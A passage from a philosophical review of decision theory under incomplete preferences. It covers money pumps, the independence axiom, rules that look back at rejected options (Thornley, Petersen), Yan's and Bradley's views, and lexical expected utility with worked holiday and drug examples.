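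Someone who thinks that Kay may take either box at the start can deny that anything has gone wrong, because swapping in both cases amounts to taking the right box. Bales, Cohen, Handfield and Schoenfield can therefore avoid the inconsistency in this tree, but not in Abraham's, which contains no uncertainty. This reply also doesn't work for the holiday puzzle that Bradley discusses in *Pick the sugar*, because there the agent, rather than a coin, decides which good gets the money.

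### Why independence survives

A set of utility functions satisfies independence because each function in it does. Write EU(X) for the expected utility of X on one of the functions, and suppose that X and Y are each mixed with Z, so that the agent gets Z with probability 1 − p. Then

EU(X mixed with Z) − EU(Y mixed with Z) = p × (EU(X) − EU(Y)).

Mixing shrinks the difference between X and Y but never reverses it. So if every function favours X before the mixing, every function still favours it afterwards, and if the functions disagree before, they still disagree.

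For this reason, Kay's preferences never require her to leave a plan that was acceptable at the start. If they did, then at some later point that she had a chance of reaching, she would prefer another option to the one in her plan. By independence, a plan that differed from hers only at that point would have been better from the start. But she adopted her plan because no available plan was better. Abraham's values likewise permit him to turn back but never require it, and this argument extends that result to uncertain outcomes.

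The argument covers only one change of plan at a time. By Kay's preferences, changing from "keep in both cases" to "swap only on heads" is not a loss, and neither is changing from "swap only on heads" to "swap in both cases", but making both changes is a loss. Independence cannot prevent this, because "not worse than" is not transitive when preferences are incomplete.

Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees*, study how often this mismatch arises. They ask whether a rule for choosing gives the same answer for the rest of a tree when it is considered alone as when it is considered as part of the whole tree. Almost no rule except maximising expected utility does so in every tree, and even that can fail at points the agent had no chance of reaching. Of two common rules for incomplete preferences, one permits any option to which no other is preferred,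 and the other permits any option that is best on at least one function in the set. Neither rule ever rejects a step on arrival that belongs to an acceptable plan, but both can permit a step on arrival that belongs to no acceptable plan, such as Kay's six-day holiday in March. Even this comparison would not detect her two swaps, since each is acceptable both on arrival and as part of a whole plan.

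*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that independence conflicts with another attractive principle, negative dominance, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Under negative dominance, an agent should not prefer one gamble to another unless it prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The paper presents this conflict as a reason to look for a decision theory that gives up independence and keeps negative dominance.

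Francis and Gustafsson instead reject negative dominance, and they give a good example. A new employee can choose a package of $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or a gamble with an even chance of each of two others: $100,000 with 55 days, or $200,000 with 5 days. She may not prefer the certain package to either of the others. But the gamble gives her $150,000 and 30 days on average, so the certain package is better in both respects if the value she places on an extra dollar or an extra day doesn't depend on how many she already has. It then seems reasonable for her to prefer the certain package to the gamble.

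### Giving up ordering or giving up independence

Many theorists would rather give up independence than completeness, because people's choices so often violate independence, as in Allais's lotteries. Seidenfeld (1988) compares the two options in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*. "Ordering" is the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. Seidenfeld defends Isaac Levi's theory, which drops ordering and uses sets of probability and utility functions.

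Allais's lotteries show what can go wrong without independence. Suppose two games each have 100 tickets. In both games, a player who draws one of the first 34 tickets learns this and then chooses between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. The other 66 tickets pay $2,400 in the first game and nothing in the second. Someone with the usual preferences plans to take the certain $2,400 in the first game and the gamble in the second. But once the player has drawn one of the 34 tickets, the two games offer the same choice. A player who then prefers the certain money must abandon the plan for the second game to act on that preference, and one who prefers the gamble must abandon the plan for the first. Kay's values never require this kind of change of plan.

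A sophisticated player avoids this trouble by reasoning backwards. Seidenfeld's objection to such players concerns indifference. Suppose the player would be indifferent between the certain money and the gamble after drawing one of the 34 tickets. Replacing one with the other at that point should then make no difference to the player's earlier choices. It can make a difference if the player's preferences violate independence, because the player may value two options equally on their own but not as parts of a larger gamble. An agent with a set of utility functions does not have this problem, because it is indifferent between two options only when they have the same expected utility on every function. Replacing one with the other then leaves the value of every plan unchanged.

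Rabinowicz challenged this argument, and Seidenfeld replied in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility* (2000). *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) also treats how we model future choices between indifferent options as the central issue, and finds the argument more persuasive than its critics had thought. But the argument applies less widely than it may seem to, because its test replaces options between which the agent is indifferent, and Kay is not indifferent between the holiday and the course. She can therefore pass the test and still swap in both cases. The 2010 paper offers a separate argument for the axioms of expected utility, based on sure losses, and treats Seidenfeld's as relevant for those who do not think sure losses matter.

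Two replies appeared alongside Seidenfeld's article, and the journal's *Editors' Note* summarises the disagreement. Edward McClennen would rather give up independence than ordering. This fits his defence of resolute choice, since a resolute player carries out the original plan in both of the games above. Peter Hammond would keep both independence and ordering.

### When the probabilities are imprecise

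Preferences can also be incomplete because the agent does not know what to believe. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, imagine a government advised by experts who agree about the value of every outcome but not about the probabilities. Under a unanimity rule, the government prefers one policy to another only if every expert gives it a higher expected utility. This rule has the same structure as Kay's set of utility functions, with probabilities in place of utilities.

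Unanimous preferences stay consistent when new evidence arrives, as long as each expert updates by the standard rule of probability. They are consistent if the government prefers F to G after learning a fact exactly when it preferred, before learning the fact, to replace G with F in the event that the fact was true. Each expert maximises expected utility and meets this condition, so their unanimous preferences meet it too. But the condition covers only one replacement at a time, so it does not rule out combinations of permitted choices like Kay's two swaps.

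A government has to do something even when its experts disagree, and one popular proposal is to choose the policy with the best worst case. The government values each policy at the lowest expected utility that any expert gives it, which makes its preferences complete but can also make them inconsistent. Bastianello and colleagues give an example about climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The experts agree that the probability of low sensitivity is one third. The probability of medium sensitivity could be anything from zero to two thirds, and the remaining probability goes to high sensitivity.

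| Policy | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| G | 0 | 10 | 10 |

G yields 10 unless sensitivity is low, so its expected utility is about 6.7 whichever expert is right. F's expected utility could be as low as 3.3, if high sensitivity is impossible, so the government chooses G. It then learns that sensitivity is not high. The probability of low sensitivity is now between one third and one, so F's worst case is still 3.3, while G's has fallen to zero. The government now prefers F. If it had learned that sensitivity was high, it would have been indifferent. So when it chose G, it knew that it would later find F at least as good whatever it learned, and might find it better.

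The unanimity rule ranks neither policy above the other, before or after the news, so it never requires the switch. The worst-case rule requires it because that rule violates the sure-thing principle. F and G have the same outcome if sensitivity is high, yet the government's preference between them depends on whether it counts that possibility. The worst-case rule makes the government's preferences complete, but it also creates the problem that Seidenfeld found in theories without independence.

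Bastianello and colleagues repair the rule by adding experts. Each new expert combines one existing expert's probabilities for what the government might learn with other experts' probabilities given each piece of news. In the example, a new expert could agree with one existing expert that sensitivity is certainly not high, and with another that it is certainly low if it is not high. That expert gives G an expected utility of zero. F's worst case is still 3.3, so the government chooses F at the start and has no reason to change.

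The original experts all put the probability of low sensitivity at one third, but the new experts' estimates range from one ninth to one. Suppose a third policy pays 10 if sensitivity is low and nothing otherwise. Every original expert prefers G, with an expected payoff of 6.7, to this policy, with 3.3. Once the new experts are included, G's lowest expected payoff is zero and the third policy's is 1.1, so the government chooses the third policy. It can now keep to its plan, but every original expert would have rejected that plan. Bastianello and colleagues accept this as a response to greater uncertainty. Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, whose work they build on, think instead that consistency over time is compelling only for comparisons that such uncertainty does not affect.

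## Can a rule that looks back at rejected options keep the agent on course?

Abraham's values permit him to turn back but don't require it, so a rule against turning back would protect him from loss without requiring him to act against his values. The simplest candidate is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down.

As before, A is staying at home, B is the sacrifice and A− is turning back. When Abraham sets out, he turns down A. At the mountain he can choose B or A−, but A− is worse than A, so the rule excludes it and leaves him with B. Similarly, once Kay has turned down the seven-day beach holiday in January, she cannot take the six-day one in March, so she takes the painting course.

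Kay would probably welcome this. Abraham's case is more troubling, because a rule meant to save him from a loss of trust commits him to killing his son. He can't object that B is worse than A−, since his values do not rank them. Broome would not require Abraham to follow the rule, just as he would not require Sartre's student to stay on the second day.

### When the simple rule works

Elliott Thornley defends the rule in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, which argues that agents can avoid foreseeable losses without maximising expected utility. Thornley assumes that the agent has transitive preferences, knows in advance which swaps will be available, and can reason backwards from its later choices. Under these assumptions, the rule never makes the agent act against a preference.

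The rule never requires Kay to take an option she likes less than another she could choose. Suppose she has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule excludes X because X is worse than A. If she likes Y even less than X, then Y is also worse than A, and the rule excludes both. Kay could face such a choice only if she had given up A when everything that could follow was worse than A. An agent that looks ahead would not do that, but one without foresight might, and it would then have to break the rule because every remaining option is excluded.

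The rule also blocks Gustafsson's four-offer argument, in which Kay is compelled to pay ten dollars for a holiday she could have kept for free. That argument begins with the danger that she will decline the course at offer 3 and then take the course less ten dollars at offer 4. The look-back rule forbids this, so she can safely decline offer 3 and no longer has to pay at offer 1.

She may still choose to pay, though. At offer 1 she has not yet turned anything down, so the rule has nothing to exclude. Thornley writes that the rule protects an agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences, but this is true only if the agent also considers what it could still get.

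### Looking ahead as well as back

John Wentworth had suggested a more cautious policy of swapping only for something you prefer to what you have. An agent that follows it never gives up A for B, so it can't end up with A−. Thornley showed that a different pump defeats this policy. Suppose Kay owns the six-day holiday and can swap it for the course, then swap the course for the seven-day holiday. She does not prefer the course to the six-day holiday, so she refuses the first swap and misses the extra day.

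The simple look-back rule has the same weakness, because Kay has not yet rejected anything when she decides whether to make the first swap. Thornley therefore proposed a fuller rule called Caprice. It rules out any series of swaps if another available series leads to something the agent prefers, and lets the agent pick freely among the rest. The table compares four policies in the two pumps. A+ is slightly better than A, and neither A+ nor A− is better or worse than B.

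| Policy | A, then B, then A− | A, then B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap that is not for the worse | Ends with A− | Ends with A+ |
| Swap only for something better | Keeps A | Keeps A and misses A+ |
| Take nothing worse than a rejected option | Ends with A or B | May keep A and miss A+ |
| Look back and ahead (Caprice) | Ends with A or B | Ends with B or A+ |

Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which swaps will become available, and that small decision trees obscure this. Thornley responds by treating an uncertain swap as a gamble. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will later offer Kay the seven-day holiday for the course, and that she would accept with probability p. If she swaps her six-day holiday for the course now, she will end up with the seven-day holiday with probability 0.5p and the course otherwise. Caprice requires the swap if she prefers this gamble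 to the six-day holiday, and permits either choice if she has no preference.

Treating the course and the six-day holiday as tied leads to circular preferences, as in Francis and Gustafsson's three rotating gambles. A critic would be treating them as tied if they argued that she should always take the gamble because it can't turn out worse than the six-day holiday and might turn out better.

### Petersen's rule

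Sami Petersen gives a more general version of this idea in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which grew out of work on designing AI agents that accept being shut down. The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. An agent may follow a plan from a given point of choice if the plan meets two conditions:

- It is acceptable among the plans still available at that point.
- No other plan that is acceptable at that point was more choiceworthy earlier, in the sense of being acceptable then when this one was not.

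In March, Kay finds both the course and the six-day holiday acceptable. But in January, waiting for the course was an acceptable plan and waiting for the six-day holiday was not. The second condition therefore excludes the six-day holiday. It works only as a tie-breaker among plans that meet the first condition, so it never requires her to act against a preference.

Petersen takes the test of acceptability from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first rejects every option to which it prefers another. It then rejects any option that it finds exactly as good as one it has rejected, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to reject. Suppose Kay prefers the seven-day beach holiday to the six-day one and is indifferent between the six-day holiday and a weekend in the mountains, but has no view about how the weekend compares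 with the seven-day holiday. The usual test would let her take the weekend. Bradley's test would not, because she finds the weekend exactly as good as the six-day holiday, which she has rejected.

This extra step matters only for people whose preferences are not transitive, like this version of Kay. Petersen's main results need only a weaker condition, named after Kotaro Suzumura, which rules out any circle of preferences that contains at least one strict preference. Unlike Alex with his three computers, an agent that meets this condition could always fill in its missing preferences to get a complete and transitive ranking.

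Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. When outcomes are certain, an agent that meets Suzumura's condition is unexploitable even if it considers only the next choice. Gustafsson's four offers are not a counterexample, because the rule of precaution, rather than her preferences, forces Kay to pay.

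Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, also makes the agent opportunistic. In a tree without uncertainty, an agent that follows it can reach every outcome that was acceptable at the start and no others. This is a clear advantage over Gustafsson's rule of precaution, which required Kay to book in January and give up the course. Petersen's rule lets her wait and take the course, and it excludes only the six-day holiday.

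The results extend to uncertain outcomes. If a naive chooser follows the rule, the plans it accepts later are exactly those it would have accepted earlier, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition fails, for example, when a reliable predictor pays only people who will later act in a certain way. A sophisticated chooser does not need the condition if it uses Petersen's rule when reasoning backwards, but if it uses only Bradley's rule for single choices, it can still end up with something worse than it could have had. A resolute chooser needs no such proof, because it carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start.

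All of this assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same, that it assigns each event a precise probability, and that it remembers what it could have had. Under uncertainty, remembering past choices is not enough. In the puzzle of the two boxes, each of Kay's swaps belongs to some acceptable plan, so Petersen's guarantee covers her only if she evaluates her whole plan, including what she would have done had the coin landed the other way.

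### Does the agent end up with complete preferences?

A rule that breaks ties based on past choices may seem to gradually complete the agent's preferences. After enough choices, the agent might behave like one that ranks every option. Petersen calls this trammelling.

Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent would have a reason to complete its preferences in advance. They imagine two friends who share a pizza and swap it only if neither objects. The first prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, and the second prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. The first therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and the second vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose each agrees to give up that veto with some probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer.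 An agent with incomplete preferences could gain in the same way by settling some of its comparisons at random.

This is the pump that ends in A+, with mushroom as A, anchovy as B and pepperoni as A+. The agreement helps the friends because they otherwise refuse any swap that is not a clear improvement. An agent that looks ahead would exclude keeping the mushroom pizza when it could get pepperoni, so it gains nothing from the agreement. Thornley adds that even an agent that cannot look ahead may gain nothing from settling a comparison. Suppose it must choose between A and B, and there is then an equal chance that it can swap B for A+ or A for B+. If it chooses A with probability p and always keeps what it has chosen, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is one half whatever p is.

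Petersen's own reply to the worry about trammelling is to distinguish what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it does choose. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but this does not show that it preferred hay. Similarly, once Kay has decided to wait, we can predict that she will take the course over the six-day holiday. This looks like a preference, but it results from a choice she made at the start, when she was free to pick either the course or the seven-day holiday.

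Her behaviour in separate decisions can confirm that her preferences are still incomplete. She may take the course when the only alternative is the seven-day holiday, and take the six-day holiday when the only alternative is the course. No complete and transitive ranking allows both choices, since it would have to rank the course at least as high as seven days, seven days above six, and six days at least as high as the course.

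Wentworth is not satisfied, because an agent's behaviour after it has picked a plan is what matters for controlling it. This is a fair objection to anyone who relies on the agent to stay neutral. If Kay has decided to wait for the course, she will refuse the six-day holiday however often someone offers it. Petersen's argument shows that her values have not changed, but it does not show that an observer could tell this from watching her carry out one plan.

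Petersen also accepts that some trammelling occurs when an agent meets options it had not imagined. Suppose Kay chooses the course over the seven-day holiday, and someone unexpectedly offers her a six-day holiday in exchange. An extended version of the rule still requires her to refuse, because she could have had seven days. The rule therefore settles the comparison between the course and the six-day holiday, which her values leave open.

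There is a limit to how far the rule can narrow the agent's options. Suppose options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Then the best option in each class remains open, however many choices the agent has made. If beach holidays form one class and painting courses another, Kay can always choose between the best holiday and the best course.

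Kay's options probably don't sort so neatly. If the course is better than a dismal beach holiday, as Broome supposes, she can compare the course with the dismal holiday and the dismal holiday with seven good days at the beach, but not the course with the seven good days. Her options then don't form separate classes, so this limit does not apply. Another of Petersen's results does apply. If Kay's preferences are transitive, her choice stays open among options that are all incommensurable with each other, as long as there is no option at all that she prefers to any of them.

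### Yan's three principles

Petersen and Thornley show that an agent can avoid losses by looking back. It is a further question whether an agent that ignores the past, and ends up with less, has made a mistake. Yan argues in *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* that it has not. The argument starts from three principles that all seem true:

- Losses: when outcomes are certain, it is less rational to make a series of choices that you know will end worse than another available series than to make one that you do not know will end worse.
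- Parts: if one series of choices is more rational than another, some of the individual choices in them must differ in how rational they are, in a way that favours the first series.
- Availability: when only values matter to a choice, one option can be more rational to choose than another only if some difference in value between the options now available favours it.

The principle of parts resembles Gustafsson's decomposition, and the principle of availability resembles separability. Yan's versions are comparative and don't assume that choosing either of two incommensurable options is fully rational, so someone who thinks every such choice falls short of full rationality must still answer the argument.

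Yan proves that the principles conflict by comparing two decision trees. In tree 1, Kay chooses in January between a seven-day holiday and the ordinary course. If she takes the course, she can swap it in March for a six-day holiday. In tree 2, she chooses in January between a six-day holiday and a slightly longer course. If she takes the holiday, she can swap it in March for the ordinary course. Every holiday is incommensurable with every course.

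| | Rejected in January | Has in March | Can swap for | Avoids a loss by choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | Seven-day holiday | Ordinary course | Six-day holiday | Ordinary course |
| Tree 2 | Longer course | Six-day holiday | Ordinary course | Six-day holiday |

The principle of losses implies that swapping is less rational than keeping in both trees. In each tree, the two series begin with the same choice in January, so the principle of parts implies that the difference lies in the March choice. It must then be more rational to choose the course in tree 1 and the six-day holiday in tree 2. But both trees offer the same two options in March. The principle of availability therefore requires the difference in value between them to favour the course and also to favour the holiday. Both cannot be true, so we must give up at least one of the principles.

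People with different views of incommensurability may give up different principles. Someone who thinks, like Regan, that one option is really better can reject the principle of losses, because swapping to the better option could be right even if a still better one is no longer available. Someone who thinks, like Broome, that the comparison is vague might reject the principle of parts, because on that view the pair of choices is definitely wrong even though neither choice is definitely wrong by itself.

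Yan replies that anyone who judges a series separately from its parts must explain what Kay should do when the two judgements conflict, as when each choice is fine on its own but the series is irrational. One possibility is that there is no overall answer about what to do in March. But every choice completes many series, including the series of all the choices Kay has ever made, so rationality would then consist of a great many judgements with no way to settle conflicts between them. If the judgement about the single choice always prevails, the judgement about the series has no practical effect. If the judgement about the series sometimes prevails, options that are no longer available affect what Kay should do, which violates the principle of availability. Yan therefore thinks the dispute is about whether Kay should care in March about what she could have had in January.

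### Is looking back a sunk-cost error?

A person commits the sunk-cost fallacy by basing a decision on a past cost. Yan borrows an example from David Ramsey Steele, in which Hillary has paid for half a canal. If the same half-canal were a natural feature of the landscape, she would not think it worth completing. The money she has spent does not change what she would gain by completing it, so it gives her no reason to continue. Yan thinks that Kay's seven-day holiday is also a sunk cost. Kay gave it up when she chose the course, and nothing she does in March will bring it back. If someone had given her the course, she could have swapped it for the six-day holiday without making a mistake.

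Unlike Hillary, who does worse from now on if she completes the canal, Kay does no worse from now on by keeping the course. Yan grants this, and also that Kay may use a rejected option to decide between two others, much as she might flip a coin. But Yan denies that she must. If completing the canal and abandoning it were equally good, Hillary could go on because she had already built half, but she could also stop. Swapping would be irrational for Kay only if she were required to look back.

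Yan therefore rejects the principle of losses, using an argument from game theory. Suppose one parent chooses a holiday or a course for their child, and the other then decides whether to keep it or swap it. Both have the same incomplete preferences about the outcome. The second parent has no preference between keeping and swapping, whatever the first has chosen, and the first has no preference between the holiday and the course, whatever the second will do. Every pair of choices is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither parent can get a result they prefer by changing only their own choice. So the child may end up with a six-day holiday instead of a seven-day one, although neither parent has chosen irrationally. Yan treats Kay in January and Kay in March like the two parents. The prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off,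 shows that individually rational choices can together produce a bad result.

The comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is weaker than it looks. Each prisoner gains by acting selfishly, so avoiding the bad result requires a sacrifice. The second parent knows what the first has turned down and can avoid the loss without giving anything up. To conclude that this parent may ignore the rejected holiday, we must already accept that rejected options don't matter (the principle of availability). Yan acknowledges that anyone who, like Gauthier, rejects the usual analysis of the prisoner's dilemma would probably reject that principle too.

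Defenders of plans can also directly answer the charge of honouring sunk costs. Kay can justify her rule in January, when nothing is yet in the past. She can foresee that she will have no preference in March, and that if she decides arbitrarily then, she may lose a day at the beach. By deciding now to keep the course, she avoids that risk and gives up nothing she prefers. Hillary could not justify a rule of completing every canal in this way, because she could foresee that it would sometimes commit her to an expense that was not worthwhile. Bratman's modest resoluteness needs only the kind of justification Kay has, and it does not require Broome to accept that intentions are reasons. Kay's intention settles which of two options she will take without making the course any better.

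Yan avoids this answer by assuming that the agent cannot make commitments that affect its later choices, so the argument doesn't show that a planner like Kay would be wrong to look back. Yan also allows the agent to use rejected options as a tie-breaker, so it may do this every time and never suffer the loss. That is enough for Thornley, who only needs it to be possible for agents with incomplete preferences to avoid sure losses, but it doesn't show that Abraham acted irrationally when he turned back.

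In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) explains why the agent might seem irrational even if Yan is right. In one game show, you put a $50 voucher in the box with a beach holiday, then change your mind and take the box with a skiing holiday. In another, you prefer a ranch holiday to a cruise, so you put the voucher in box B, which has a five in six chance of holding the ranch holiday. You then learn that the ranch holiday is in box A and take that box. You lose the voucher both times, but only the first loss seems foolish. Doody argues that people want to tell flattering and plausible stories about themselves, since others prefer teammates who are predictable and don't lose bets. You could have hidden your change of mind in the first show by taking the box with the voucher, but in the second everyone could see that you had lost a bet.

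This may explain part of our reaction, but a simpler explanation fits Kay. She knows everything from the start, wants the same things throughout, and could avoid the loss without giving up anything she prefers. It is hard to see why her mistake would disappear if nobody, including Kay herself, cared about her story.

### The holiday puzzle

Seamus Bradley agrees that Kay's kind of loss is irrational and looks for the error in how we connect preference with permission. In a puzzle that Bradley takes from Brian Hedden, you can't compare a scuba holiday with a safari. On Monday you put $50 in the box with the tickets for one of them, and on Tuesday you choose a box. The money is not enough to make either holiday better than the other. Suppose you put it in the safari box. On Tuesday you don't prefer the safari with $50 to the scuba holiday without it, so you may apparently take the scuba box.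 But you could have had the scuba holiday and the money. Three claims conflict:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- You may choose any option to which you prefer no other available option.
- You may not take the box without the money.

Martin Peterson and Adam Elga can be read as rejecting incomplete preferences. Hedden and Doody seem willing to let you take the box without the money. Bradley rejects the claim about permission but keeps three principles that preserve most of its appeal: you must choose an option you prefer to every other, you may choose one you find at least as good as every other, and you may not choose one if you prefer another that is available. These principles settle every case in which preferences are complete. They don't settle what you may do on Tuesday, because you find neither holiday at least as good as the other.

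If we treat your incomplete preferences as several complete rankings, we can see why Monday's preferences exclude a choice that Tuesday's do not. On Monday, every ranking places the scuba holiday with the money above the scuba holiday without it, so a plan that ends with the plain scuba holiday is not best in any of them. But some rankings place both versions of the scuba holiday above both versions of the safari. Once you have put the money in the safari box, the top option in those rankings is gone, and the plain scuba holiday is the best one left. That is why Tuesday's preferences allow you to choose it, even though none of the rankings has changed.

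Some philosophers propose that you adopt one ranking when you act on Monday and keep it on Tuesday. This prevents the loss, but Bradley thinks it changes your mind more than such a small decision should. It can also exclude a good compromise. If every ranking put a third holiday a close second, you could never choose it by acting on a single ranking.

Bradley instead separates choosing, which your preferences determine, from picking, which you do when your preferences don't settle the matter. Someone who takes one of several identical cans of soup is picking, and any method will do. When two options are incommensurable, Bradley thinks some methods of picking are more rational than others, and that a rational one keeps your picks consistent over time. Putting the money in the safari box commits you to taking that box on Tuesday. You are committed even if you never formed a plan, just as making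 a statement commits you to everything that follows from it, whether or not you have thought of it. Unlike plans, these commitments can therefore cover choices you did not foresee.

This gives an answer to Yan's question of why you should look back on this particular Tuesday. You have to pick somehow, your preferences give you no reason to pick otherwise, and a general policy of keeping such commitments means that you never turn down free money. Bradley compares it with exercise, where you may have no strong reason to run today but a good reason to run regularly.

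Bradley's account is weak on the option you don't pick. It leaves open whether the safari box is obligatory on Tuesday or merely favoured, how long a commitment lasts, and whether you can cancel it by changing your mind. If the safari box is merely favoured, taking the scuba box may still be permissible, and Bradley has not kept the third claim. If the safari box is obligatory, your earlier choice limits what you may do now, even though you have the same preferences and options as someone who is simply handed the two boxes. Bradley can say that separability applies only to choosing, not to picking, but Yan's principle of availability has no such exception.

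## Does giving one value priority over all others make plans unstable?

Abraham and Kay get into trouble because their values leave some options unranked. An agent that gives one value lexical priority over another doesn't have this problem. If it can measure both values, it always knows which of two options is better, or that they are equally good. It can carry out its best plan from beginning to end without a rule about rejected options. The drawback of lexical priority is instead that the smallest difference in risk to the higher value decides every choice.

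### Two expected values for every option

Ordinary expected utility theory gives each outcome one number. Lexical expected utility, which Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, sets out in detail, gives each outcome a number for every level of priority. With two levels, u₁ measures the higher value and u₂ the lower one. The agent averages each number separately, weighted by probability, so that every option A gets a pair of expected values, EU₁(A) and EU₂(A). Option A is better than option B if

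- EU₁(A) > EU₁(B), or
- EU₁(A) = EU₁(B) and EU₂(A) > EU₂(B).

Suppose a doctor gives a patient's survival lexical priority over the patient's comfort. The patient has a disease that two drugs can cure. Drug X causes two days of headaches. It kills 50 in 1,000 patients who have a certain gene, and 1 in 1,000 of those who don't. Drug Y causes ten days of headaches and kills 1 in 1,000 patients, with or without the gene. One patient in ten has the gene. The doctor can test for it first, but the test also causes a day of headaches. The headaches all come before any fatal reaction, so the patient has them whether or not the drug is fatal.

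| Plan | Probability of death | Expected days of headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Give X now | 0.0059 | 2 |
| Give Y now | 0.001 | 10 |
| Test, then give X whatever the result | 0.0059 | 3 |
| Test, then give Y whatever the result | 0.001 | 11 |
| Test, then give Y if the gene is present and X if not | 0.001 | 3.8 |
| Test, then give X if the gene is present and Y if not | 0.0059 | 10.2 |

Here u₁ is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and u₂ is minus the number of days of headaches. Three plans have the lowest probability of death, and of these the fifth in the table causes the fewest headaches, so the doctor tests for the gene. If the gene is present, she gives Y, because X is far more dangerous. If it is absent, the drugs are equally dangerous, and she gives X to spare the patient eight days of headaches. In both cases she does what she planned.

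### Why the best plan stays best

This is no accident of the numbers. Let P be a best plan, and suppose that an agent following P has a probability p, greater than zero, of reaching a certain point of choice. Write c for the rest of P from that point on, and c′ for some other way of continuing. Let P′ be the plan that replaces c with c′ and otherwise matches P. The two plans differ only if the agent reaches that point, so for both values (i = 1 and i = 2)

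EUᵢ(P′) − EUᵢ(P) = p × (EUᵢ(c′) − EUᵢ(c)).

Suppose c′ were better than c. Then either c′ has the higher EU₁, or the two tie on EU₁ and c′ has the higher EU₂. Multiplying these differences by p keeps positive ones positive and zero ones zero, so P′ would be better than P in the same way. But P was a best plan, so c′ cannot be better than c, and the agent never has reason to leave the plan.

An agent with lexical preferences may sometimes switch to a continuation that is exactly as good as the planned one, but the equation shows that the whole plan is then also exactly as good as before, so the agent can switch any number of times without loss. Kay, by contrast, could lose a dollar through two changes, neither of which was for the worse. Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers all do equally well if their preferences are lexical.

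### The link with independence

The proof doesn't depend on there being two values. It works for any preferences that satisfy independence, which is why Kay's never required her to leave an acceptable plan. From the point of view of the start, c and c′ are two options mixed with everything else that might happen under the plan. The argument makes four further assumptions:

- On arrival, the agent compares the remaining options by the same values as before and ignores what it has given up.
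- It cares about outcomes and their overall probabilities, and not about how many stages of chance lead to them.
- It revises its probabilities by the standard rule when it learns something.
- What it plans to do at a later point doesn't affect what happens before that point.

The toxin puzzle violates the last assumption. The billionaire pays for the intention to drink, so replacing "drink" with "don't drink" in the plan changes more than what happens the next afternoon. Lexical expected utility, like ordinary expected utility, also gives no guarantee at points the agent has no chance of reaching, because a bad instruction there does not make the plan worse.

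An agent that violates independence can lose money for certain. In Gustafsson's example, someone prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a one-in-three chance of nothing, so the reversal violates independence. Suppose she owns a ticket that gives her a two-in-three chance at a coin toss for $3 million. She knows that if the ticket wins, someone will offer her a sure $1 million instead of the toss, and that she will accept. Unless she prevents the offer, her ticket therefore amounts to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers the original gamble, so she pays a small fee to prevent the offer. Whatever happens, she ends up with less than if she had paid nothing and then declined the offer.

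Someone can violate independence without reversing a preference, by preferring A to B but being indifferent between them once each is mixed with C. Gustafsson makes A slightly worse, so that the person still prefers it to B on its own but now prefers B in the mixture. The same money pump then works. This extra step assumes that preferences are transitive and that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the lottery worse.

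A lexical agent is safe from both versions. This is compatible with Peter Hammond's result that only an agent that maximises expected utility can be sure of carrying out its best plan in any tree. To derive continuity, Hammond has to assume separately that an agent's behaviour changes continuously as probabilities change. A lexical agent violates this assumption, but the proof shows that its plans stay consistent.

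### Why not call death infinitely bad?

If a single utility gives death a value of minus infinity, it can't rank options that all carry some risk of death. Smith illustrates this with three drugs that cure a fatal disease but carry a risk of death of one in five, one in 100 and one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously give the third. But any positive probability multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected utility and the doctor may give any of them. The same would be true of all six plans in the table above. Pairs of numbers avoid this, because a one in 100 risk of death gives a first number of −0.01, which is better than the −0.2 for a one in five risk.

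A single number can also represent this priority if it comes from a richer number system. Non-standard numbers include every real number, along with numbers larger than all of them and positive numbers smaller than every positive real. Let H be an infinitely large number, and give each outcome the utility H × u₁ + u₂. Half of H is smaller than H, which isn't true of ordinary infinity. The doctor's best plan has an expected utility of −0.001H − 3.8, and giving X now has −0.0059H − 2. The plan's expected utility is larger by 0.0049H − 1.8, which is still infinitely large.

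Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *When No Price Is Right* that non-standard numbers can represent a wide range of preferences that violate continuity. The title refers to options with no fair price, meaning that the agent would regard no sum of money as exactly as good. They also cite Joseph Halpern's result that non-standard utilities can represent every lexical ordering and some preferences that no lexical ordering captures. The consistency proof applies to all of these preferences, because multiplying a non-standard number by an ordinary positive probability does not change its sign.

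### Any difference in risk decides

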